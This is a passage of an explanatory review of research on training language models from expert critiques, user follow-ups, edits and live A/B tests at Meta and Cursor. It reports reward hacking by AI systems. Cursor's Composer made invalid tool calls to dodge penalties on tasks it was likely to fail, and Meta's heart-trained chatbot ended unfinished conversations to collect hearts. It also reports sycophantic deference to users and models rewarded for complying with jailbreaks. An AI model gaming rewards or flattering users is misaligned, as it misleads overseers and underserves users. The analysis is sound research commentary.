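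The experts' written reasons show more clearly what the others missed. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it turned a couple of vague symptoms into a likely diagnosis. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the request. It also tended to treat detail as clarity, whereas the experts often preferred short, plain answers. Some psychologists worried that too much information could make an anxious reader feel worse.

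With a good rubric, people without clinical training can apply some of this knowledge. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters who weren't domain experts reached substantial agreement when they applied the criteria. A single model judge also showed promising agreement with the human consensus, slightly better than that of a panel of models.

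### Nine experts who were hard to imitate

Written criteria worked much less well for judging business ideas. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, give the same scores as nine experts in language technology and IT. The experts had scored business proposals, which were generated from patents, on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

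Without any information about the expert, the model was right between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert it was imitating. The researchers then tried showing it examples of the expert's scores, fine-tuning it on such examples, and model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. No method worked best for every expert, and even with the best method for each, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

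The experts had also described in a questionnaire how they score proposals. When the researchers added these criteria to the information used for model editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. It rose for one and stayed the same for the other. Explanations of particular scores didn't help either. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so some may have been rationalizing. Model editing, which was developed mostly for changing facts, may also be a poor way to teach a model a set of rules.

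About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% dropped by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how much expert judgment shifts in general. They do suggest that a rubric can go out of date even when professional guidance hasn't changed.

The difference between this study and the work on psychosis is probably due to what the experts were judging. A rater can usually see in the text whether a reply endorses a delusion, but an expert needs knowledge of the market and a sense of what matters to judge whether a product is innovative or whether anyone needs it. In the study of nine experts, average accuracy was 36% for technical validity, 6% for whether the proposal met a real need, and 4% for innovativeness. Rubrics are therefore likely to work best for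 faults visible in the answer.

### Refreshing a cheap grader

A developer may need hundreds of thousands of judgments to train a model, far more than a few experts can give. The developer can train a grader to imitate the experts, but the model being trained soon learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests whether occasionally updating the grader can keep it useful.

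The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. A copy of each model served as its grader. In the most successful version, the expert first critiqued and scored the starting model's answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the grader on the critiques and scores. They then trained the model against this grader for a few hundred steps, had the expert critique answers from the latest version, fine-tuned the grader again and continued.

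A simple approximation shows why the updates matter. After one small step of training,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

where η is the size of the step, and the average runs over answers that the model currently writes. If the grader tends to favor the answers that the expert scores highly, the step helps. As training changes the answers, the two agree less, and fresh critiques bring them back into line.

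Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the possible improvement:

(score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gave all of these scores. The model with the best score was trained directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 judgments.

| Grader | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on the critiques, updated at intervals | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
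| Fine-tuned on the critiques, updated at intervals | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The written critiques were essential, apparently because a score alone contains too little information about why an answer is good. When the researchers trained a grader for the stories only on the expert's scores, overoptimization began within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as in the most successful run. A grader trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both.

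A large caveat to these results is that the "expert" was a larger version of Claude. It gave its reasons before its score, whereas the nine human experts explained their standards afterwards, and their explanations made the imitation worse. Human critiques may therefore be less useful than these results suggest, and they would also be expensive. Even the cheapest fine-tuned version used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update, while OpenAI's clinicians reviewed about 1,800 answers for the October comparison.

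The expert's score was also an imperfect target. Ye and Benton trained the model directly on it but had to stop early because, after enough training, the model's answers became alike.

### Whether users share the experts' standards

Experts may hold a model to standards that its users never asked for. A small risk to the kidneys might worry a pharmacist more than it worries a man who just wants to walk without pain. Researchers at Meta have similarly argued that paid annotators don't represent users.

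The usual reply is that users often can't see the errors. Someone who likes an answer containing a false claim about carbohydrates presumably wants correct advice, as the dietitian does, and would change their mind if they knew the claim was false. This reply seems right for factual mistakes and missed warning signs, and in those cases a developer should give the expert's judgment more weight than the user's approval.

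Expert feedback works less well where experts make judgments about how people should live. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them. Many clinicians would approve of this reply, but the user may understand the risks and still disagree. Clinical training gives an expert less authority on that choice than on whether two drugs interact.

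A developer could separate the two cases by showing users both answers with the expert's reasons and asking which they prefer. Users who switched to the expert's choice had probably missed something the expert noticed, though some might just be deferring to authority. Any disagreement that remained would more likely be about values. Neither OpenAI's clinician reviews nor the study of dietitians and psychologists included such a test. Developers can also disregard expert feedback that is correct, as OpenAI did when it overruled its expert testers before the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

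## Experiments that learn from logged conversations and edits

Users often reply to a poor answer by saying what is wrong with it. Researchers have turned these replies into training data without asking anyone for a rating, mostly using small open models. Much of this work draws on WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in return for sharing them.

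### What users write next

For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat by type. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 5% repeated it without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

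Such counts are rough because software is poor at spotting feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 conversations by hand and compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. Only 61% of the messages the model flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the hand-labeled feedback.

Early methods mostly ignored what users said. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots trained on signals such as whether the user replied and how long the conversation lasted. Human annotators preferred some of the results. But rewarding longer conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because provoking people gets them to reply. When the researchers rewarded signs of joy as well as length, the share of controversial messages fell from 17% to 8.5%. In *Retrospective Learning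 from Interactions* (2024), the model itself labels each user's follow-up message as positive, neutral or negative.

Newer methods also use the content of the message. They rest on the assumption, stated in *UPSHIFT* (2026), that users on average step in to make the next answer more satisfying to them. This is plausible, but it concerns only users' approval.

### Turning a complaint into a better answer

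*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to build pairs of chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4 first looked for messages that showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using 18 criteria such as gratitude, requests for revision and complaints about factual errors. It then summarized what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers. The answer that had drawn the complaint became the rejected one, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen one by answering the original request again, following the summary.

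Suppose the man with the sore knee receives draft B, which warns about his kidneys, and replies that it's too long and he just wants the dose. GPT-4 would record a preference for short, direct answers and might write something close to draft A as the chosen answer. Shi and colleagues also instructed the model that "The response should be safe", which could save the warning, but only if the model classifies leaving it out as unsafe.

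The process produced 20,281 samples. In a second version of the data, the small model being trained wrote both answers. Small models followed the summarized preferences only about half the time, compared with more than 70% for GPT-4, so the researchers discarded pairs that failed a check.

For that check, GPT-4 compared the two answers using the user's preferences as a checklist. Without the checklist, it often favored the answer written without regard to those preferences. With it, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time. Models trained on WildFeedback did better on standard benchmarks and on the checklist test. But the training targets and the checklists both came from users' complaints, so the checklist result mainly shows that the models learned to do what such complaints ask.

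Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own answers in response to users' complaints. They also summarized each user's past conversations as a "persona" and included it in the prompt during direct preference optimization (DPO). A model trained on users' average preference would disappoint many of them, because their tastes vary widely. In a sample of 5,000, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones.

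When a user hadn't complained, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers and scored them with a reward model that was also given the persona. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

The users' complaints don't always fit the answers they are paired with. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A complaint about something ChatGPT left out may therefore follow a Llama answer that included it.

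| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without seeing the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

For the first column of results, OpenAI's o3 model used the earlier conversations of 100 users to predict how each would judge the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, after correcting for answer length.

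Guided rewriting raised the first score by 19.5 points, but training on new answers written without the complaint raised it by 13.8. On AlpacaEval, information about the user raised either method's score by less than one point. A large gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from its users.

The results also depended heavily on a reward model that filtered out poor rewrites. Guided rewriting gained 23.4 points on the user test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. The reward model, which had been trained on other data, therefore strongly influenced which complaints the assistant learned from.

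### Learning in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes hindsight self-distillation, which trains a model to answer as if it had seen the user's objection in advance. The method uses no rewritten answer, relying instead on the fact that a model can often correct itself after an objection.

The model first writes an answer y to a conversation x, and the user replies with a message o. The researchers then add o to the original prompt, marked as a future message, and compute how probable the same model now finds each token of its old answer. Each token gets an advantage:

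A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here y_i is the token in position i, and y_<i is the sequence of tokens before it. If a token is more probable given the reply, its advantage is positive and training reinforces it; if it is less probable, training discourages it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave YES a probability of 0.80 and gives it 0.84 after seeing the objection. The advantage for YES is log(0.84/0.80), or about 0.05. If the probability of the comma after YES falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the comma's advantage is about −3.0. Training then barely changes the probability of YES but makes the comma much less likely, so the model is more likely to stop after one word next time. A thumbs-down on the whole answer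 would also have penalized the correct YES.

When the model writes the answer itself, the average advantage at each position is the negative of the KL divergence between the model's ordinary probabilities and its probabilities in hindsight. Raising the average advantage therefore brings the two sets of probabilities closer together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from the WildFeedback collection, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in these logs, so the training only approximated the method described above.

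| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard prompts (ArenaHard) | Creative writing (ArenaHard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
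| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The largest gain was 8.2 points, by Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers. Qwen3-4B got worse on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. No model gained more than 1.3 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore reflect a style that the judge rates highly.

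Imitation of the logged answers doesn't explain the gains. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The choice of conversations also mattered. When trained on random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval instead of 51.9, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude, from a simplified model of a conversation, that the method can be seen as maximizing the user's hidden reward. They assume that users are more likely to send replies they find more rewarding, and that the language model draws ideal statistical inferences from those replies. Under these assumptions, the expected advantage of a whole answer is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the average reward to the user and Z is a normalizing term.

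That conclusion holds only if Z is about the same for every answer, and it may not be. If one answer makes every possible reply five points more rewarding, r and log Z both rise by five and the expected advantage doesn't change. Even when the conclusion holds, r measures the user's approval rather than their interests.

In a separate test of personalization, Qwen3-4B adapted to a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers. A judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted to the new ones. But the same model played both the user and the judge, and the researchers told the judge to ignore factual correctness.

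### Learning from what users change

Someone who asks an assistant to draft an email will often edit the draft before sending it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from such edits:

- The edited text y′ can serve as a demonstration. Training raises log π(y′ | x), the log-probability of writing the edited text in the first place.
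- The edited text can serve as the preferred answer and the original draft as the rejected one, for example in DPO.
- The amount of editing can serve as a cost. A second model learns to predict the cost of a draft, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to keep it low.

Edited texts work best as demonstrations when users fix everything. Misra and colleagues assume that edits tend to move a draft toward the ideal text, and that users reach the ideal in one edit with a probability of at least γ. Under these assumptions, one round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the distribution of drafts and the ideal distribution. The edited texts are good examples to imitate if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.1, they may keep most of the drafts' faults, but an edited text is probably better than its draft, so the pair is still useful as preference data.

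The experiments tested this with simulated users. Qwen3-32B edited summaries and emails written by Llama-3.1-8B, following hidden preferences. A thorough editor applied every preference, while a partial editor applied only some each time. The table shows how much a thorough editor then had to change the trained assistants' drafts, relative to draft length.

| Training | Summaries, trained on thorough edits | Summaries, trained on partial edits | Emails, trained on thorough edits | Emails, trained on partial edits |
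|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training on demonstrations helped little with summaries when the editor made only partial edits. Training on preferences did better in that case, but it did worse than no training when the editor was thorough. No method was best in every setting. The researchers did not test learning from cost because it was too hard to implement, and they left a study with people to future work.

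In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had paid annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked in 277 answers and give reasons. Llama-3.1-8B then fixed the disliked passages one at a time, and each version counted as preferred over the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model scored 1634 Elo points, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. The 169-point gap implies a win rate of about 73%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Choosing between two answers and marking passages took only 9% longer than choosing alone.

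However, if a user doesn't notice a mistake in a draft and sends the draft unchanged, the log shows no edits, just as it would for a perfect draft.

### Agents that keep learning on the job

An agent carries out tasks with tools such as files and programs, so it can learn from the results of its actions as well as from what the user says. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains OpenClaw, a personal agent, while people use it. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint. Training then uses both the score and a comparison of the model's token probabilities with and without the hint, much as in hindsight self-distillation.

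The personal agent was tested only with simulated users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The agent counted as adapted once its first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when the three users shared one model and 15.0 when each had their own. Two systems that store notes without retraining the model each needed 15.1 sessions when users were kept separate, so retraining had no clear advantage for a single user.

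Such a loop can also optimize for preferences that have little to do with learning. The agent learned to avoid bold text and numbered lists because the student didn't want a teacher to suspect AI. This satisfied the student but probably didn't help them learn mathematics.

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on extra attempts at a task, because a user normally judges only one. After receiving the user's feedback, the agent makes seven more attempts in copies of the original workspace. A frozen copy of the starting model turns the feedback into a rubric and scores the new attempts, and the agent trains on those scores. On research tasks, a small Gemma model scored 10.7 points higher on average during use than it did without learning. The gain was 5.6 points when it trained only on the attempts that the user had judged.

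The trained model did better than the untrained one in a short test even when 80% of the feedback was misleading. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the rubric, which draws on the task and the agent's work as well as the feedback. This can offset some bad feedback, but it could also dilute a valid complaint that the model misinterprets. The feedback came from a simulated user with a hidden rubric, and the researchers leave tests in people's actual work for later.

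In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) retrain an agent overnight. A stronger model repairs the day's failed attempts and checks the repairs by running them again, and the agent trains on the results. After three days of training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 40.8 on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 21.8 with OpenClaw-RL. However, the researchers used a version of OpenClaw-RL that learned only from scores, without hints. The benchmark has one synthetic user, simulated online services and four days of tasks.

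The agent still scored 39.3 when the prompts gave no hint of what the user liked. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned preferences, but the other methods' scores barely fell without hints either, and one rose from 20.9 to 23.5. The benchmark also rewards completing tasks and avoiding unnecessary steps, so the agent's stable score could partly reflect general competence.

### When the follow-up is a poor teacher

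Even praise can be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, both in WildChat and in conversations from the Arena website. Users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. In the Arena data, many praised answers came from attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safety training. Rewarding every praised answer would make the model more likely to comply with such attempts.

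Complaints are more useful, but following them doesn't always produce an answer that looks better. For requests in the Arena data that had led to complaints, the researchers had a stronger model write two new answers. One used the complaint and the other ignored it. A reward model then compared them:

| Comparison | Reward model saw the complaint | Reward model did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| New answer ignoring the complaint beat the old answer | 81% | 86% |
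| New answer using the complaint beat the old answer | 89% | 61% |
| New answer using the complaint beat the new answer ignoring it | 48% | 19% |

Most of the improvement came from using a stronger model. Even when the reward model was given the user's complaint, it scored the answer that used the complaint no higher than the one that didn't. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that guided rewrites helped, but their model was rewriting its own answers and they filtered out the poor ones.

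Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models on answers that used the complaints. The models improved on a benchmark of short questions written by people, but not on one with longer, more complex questions. The stronger model's answers may already have been good enough that an old complaint added little.

### Whether the original users were better served

Few of these studies let people judge the results, and none asked the users whose messages supplied the training data.

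| Study | Who gave the feedback | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Real ChatGPT users | Mainly GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Real ChatGPT users, and simulated users for mathematics | Models, answer keys and ten recruited people |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real ChatGPT users, and simulated users for personalization | Models, programs and answer keys |
| Misra and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users' edits |
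| CH-Wang and colleagues | Paid annotators | Four people and GPT-4 |
| Wang and colleagues, personal agent | Simulated users | Whether answers met the set preferences |
| Tan and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users and benchmarks |
| *Sleep-Time Training* | One synthetic user | Task records and a model |

The ten people in Jin and colleagues' study preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73–74% of comparisons. This is better evidence than comparisons judged by a model, but the participants were judging answers to other people's requests, so they couldn't know whether an answer would have satisfied the original user, let alone helped. Other researchers have tested models on the intended users. The company behind the code editor Cursor tries out retrained models on live users, and one research team had participants return to rate models fine-tuned for them.

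Users can also follow up to seek agreement as easily as to seek a correction. Suppose the man with the sore knee replies to draft B that his brother takes both medicines and is fine. If the model defers to him, its probability for the word "kidneys" might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, an advantage of about −1.4. Hindsight self-distillation would then make the model less likely to warn the next person who asks, even if that person would have welcomed the warning.

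Models tend to give way when users object. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that an objection sways a model more when it arrives as a follow-up than when the model compares both views side by side, and that casual objections sway models more than formal critiques. Hindsight training could therefore make models give way by default, not just under pressure. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

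Another option is to check the user's claim before learning from it. SycoDrift, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. A grader can then distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy. Labeling validity still requires someone who knows whether the claim is true, probably a pharmacist if the claim is about a drug interaction.

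Accurate corrections are useful. Jin and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions in which simulated users pointed out where the errors were. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human experts had already located the errors, so the simulated users were far more reliable than real ones would be.

Real users are probably most reliable when they can see a fault themselves, such as code that crashes or an answer that ignores the requested format. But if the man receives draft A, thanks the assistant and takes the ibuprofen, the log shows a satisfied user even if he missed a fault in the advice.

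## Live tests on the users of deployed products

An A/B test assigns users to versions of a model at random, so a large enough difference between the groups must come from the models. This avoids the main problem with comparing paid ratings from successive rounds, where the raters and prompts change along with the model. The fullest public accounts come from Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI.

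### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press on an answer to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to get more hearts.

Meta chose hearts because they predicted whether new users would come back. Among people with similar first-day activity, those whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher that day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. These are only correlations, as people who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and return more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, because only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. If the rate means hearts per message, and if hearts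 cause people to return, the largest increase in hearts Meta later achieved would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

Meta then trained a smaller Llama model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. This reward model, called P[Love], takes as input up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the answer. Meta trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that it would have enough of them. The loss is −log p for an answer that got a heart and −log(1 − p) for one that didn't, where p is the predicted probability.

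A paid rater compares two answers to the same question, but a user gives a heart to a single answer, and that heart may reflect the topic or the user's mood. Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison matters by splitting a public set of comparisons into separate answers and training on those, which lowered accuracy by only about 3%. But they labeled each answer by whether it had won its original comparison, so topic and mood couldn't distort those labels as they can distort hearts.

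P[Love] scored an answer that received a heart above one that didn't in 85% of cases. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

To check P[Love] against real behavior, Meta had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts. It then compared their average P[Love] scores with how much each model had changed the rate at which users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, and Meta concluded that it could use P[Love] to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. However, none of the ten models had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a reward model often becomes less accurate once models are trained to maximize its score.

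For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | about 110 | 128 |
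| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28% more. The aggressive version's gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 37. The interval for the moderate version is about 1 to 19. Both intervals are probably too narrow because Meta treated every message as independent. It had assigned users, not individual messages, to the three versions, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. After a correction, the interval for the 28% gain would probably still exclude zero, but the interval for the 9.7% gain might not.

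P[Love] predicted the change in hearts fairly well. Its average rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than hearts did, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### What the extra hearts cost

The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, or 16%, though the percentage means little because the zero point of such a reward model is arbitrary. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to 52%. Both heart-trained versions also gave more unsafe answers on the safety tests.

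The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though answers did not get longer. Each heart-trained version's answers also had about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. In one example, the baseline's reply to a user whose day is going badly includes a question about what is on their mind. The answer with the higher P[Love] score leaves out the question, adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources.

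People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version therefore began ending conversations the user hadn't finished, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Meta suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but leaves this for later work.

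The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts had also been most common in emotional conversations in the training data. Someone with relationship trouble may need warmth, but they may also need to hear something unwelcome, and a heart doesn't show whether comfort helped or only felt good. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they wanted more people to come back in the second week, but they don't report whether more did.

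### Companion characters trained for engagement

Meta went further with the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, making engagement the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released from the public launch in July 2024 to April 2025.

Meta tested each new version for seven days, typically on 10% of traffic, against an equal share on the current one. It measured engagement in two ways:

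- Breadth is the share of periods during the test in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group.
- Depth is the total amount of engagement per user, averaged only over users who were active at all.

Seven of the eight versions did better than the one they were tested against. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Depth alone can be misleading, because a model that drives away occasional users raises the average among those who remain. Breadth would fall in that case, so a rise in both is better evidence that people used the characters more.

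The main reward came from annotators who picked the more engaging of two answers. Meta also tried training directly on models that predict users' thumbs-up and other reactions, but concluded that these were unsuitable. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the prediction favored long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Much the same bias produced the farewells in the heart experiment. Meta used predictions of a thumbs-up, and of a reply within ten minutes, only to help choose which sampled answers to train on.

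These tests also provide some of the best live evidence that fresh data helps. Meta trained one copy of the same starting model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The fresh prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Annotators' judgments also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred answer in live annotation chats from the next three batches only 50–51% of the time, no better than chance. One trained on data through December reached 67% on the December batch. The figures don't show whether the annotators' tastes had changed or the new answers were unfamiliar to the older reward model.

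Version 12 was the only unsuccessful one of the eight. The reward model scored its responses to real users' prompts above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than any successful version had. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues attributed these results to overoptimization and decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65% in future.

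*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a recommendation system. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved some of the system's reward scores but did not significantly change engagement in an A/B test. Engagement rose when the researchers limited training to examples on which the reward model was reliable. Together with version 12, this suggests that the 0.95 correlation Meta found for hearts doesn't hold for every reward and every kind of behavior.

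The effect of the added engagement on users is less clear. Some changes probably helped them. By version 8, characters broke their creators' instructions in 5.8% of test answers, down from 26.6% in version 2, and they wrongly refused fewer requests. But someone who enjoys an evening chat and someone who neglects their friends to keep chatting both count as engaged. In the month-long experiment described earlier, an AI tuned to seek a relationship made people feel slightly better in the moment but didn't improve their long-term wellbeing. Meta's measures of success for the characters include no comparable measure of long-term wellbeing.

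### Cursor's loop for code

Cursor first trained on live users with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer can accept a suggestion with one key or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

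0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

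Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs coding tests to catch serious regressions and, if the results are good, releases the new version. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy.

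In its A/B tests, Cursor measures how much of the agent's code remains in the user's project after fixed intervals, according to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next messages to judge whether the agent did well. Moving on to another feature suggests success, while pasting in an error report from a crashed program suggests failure.

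In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the length of the test or the margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and, say, 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% did afterwards. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could have made some users happier even if the code was no better.

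Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. One was that Cursor threw out examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

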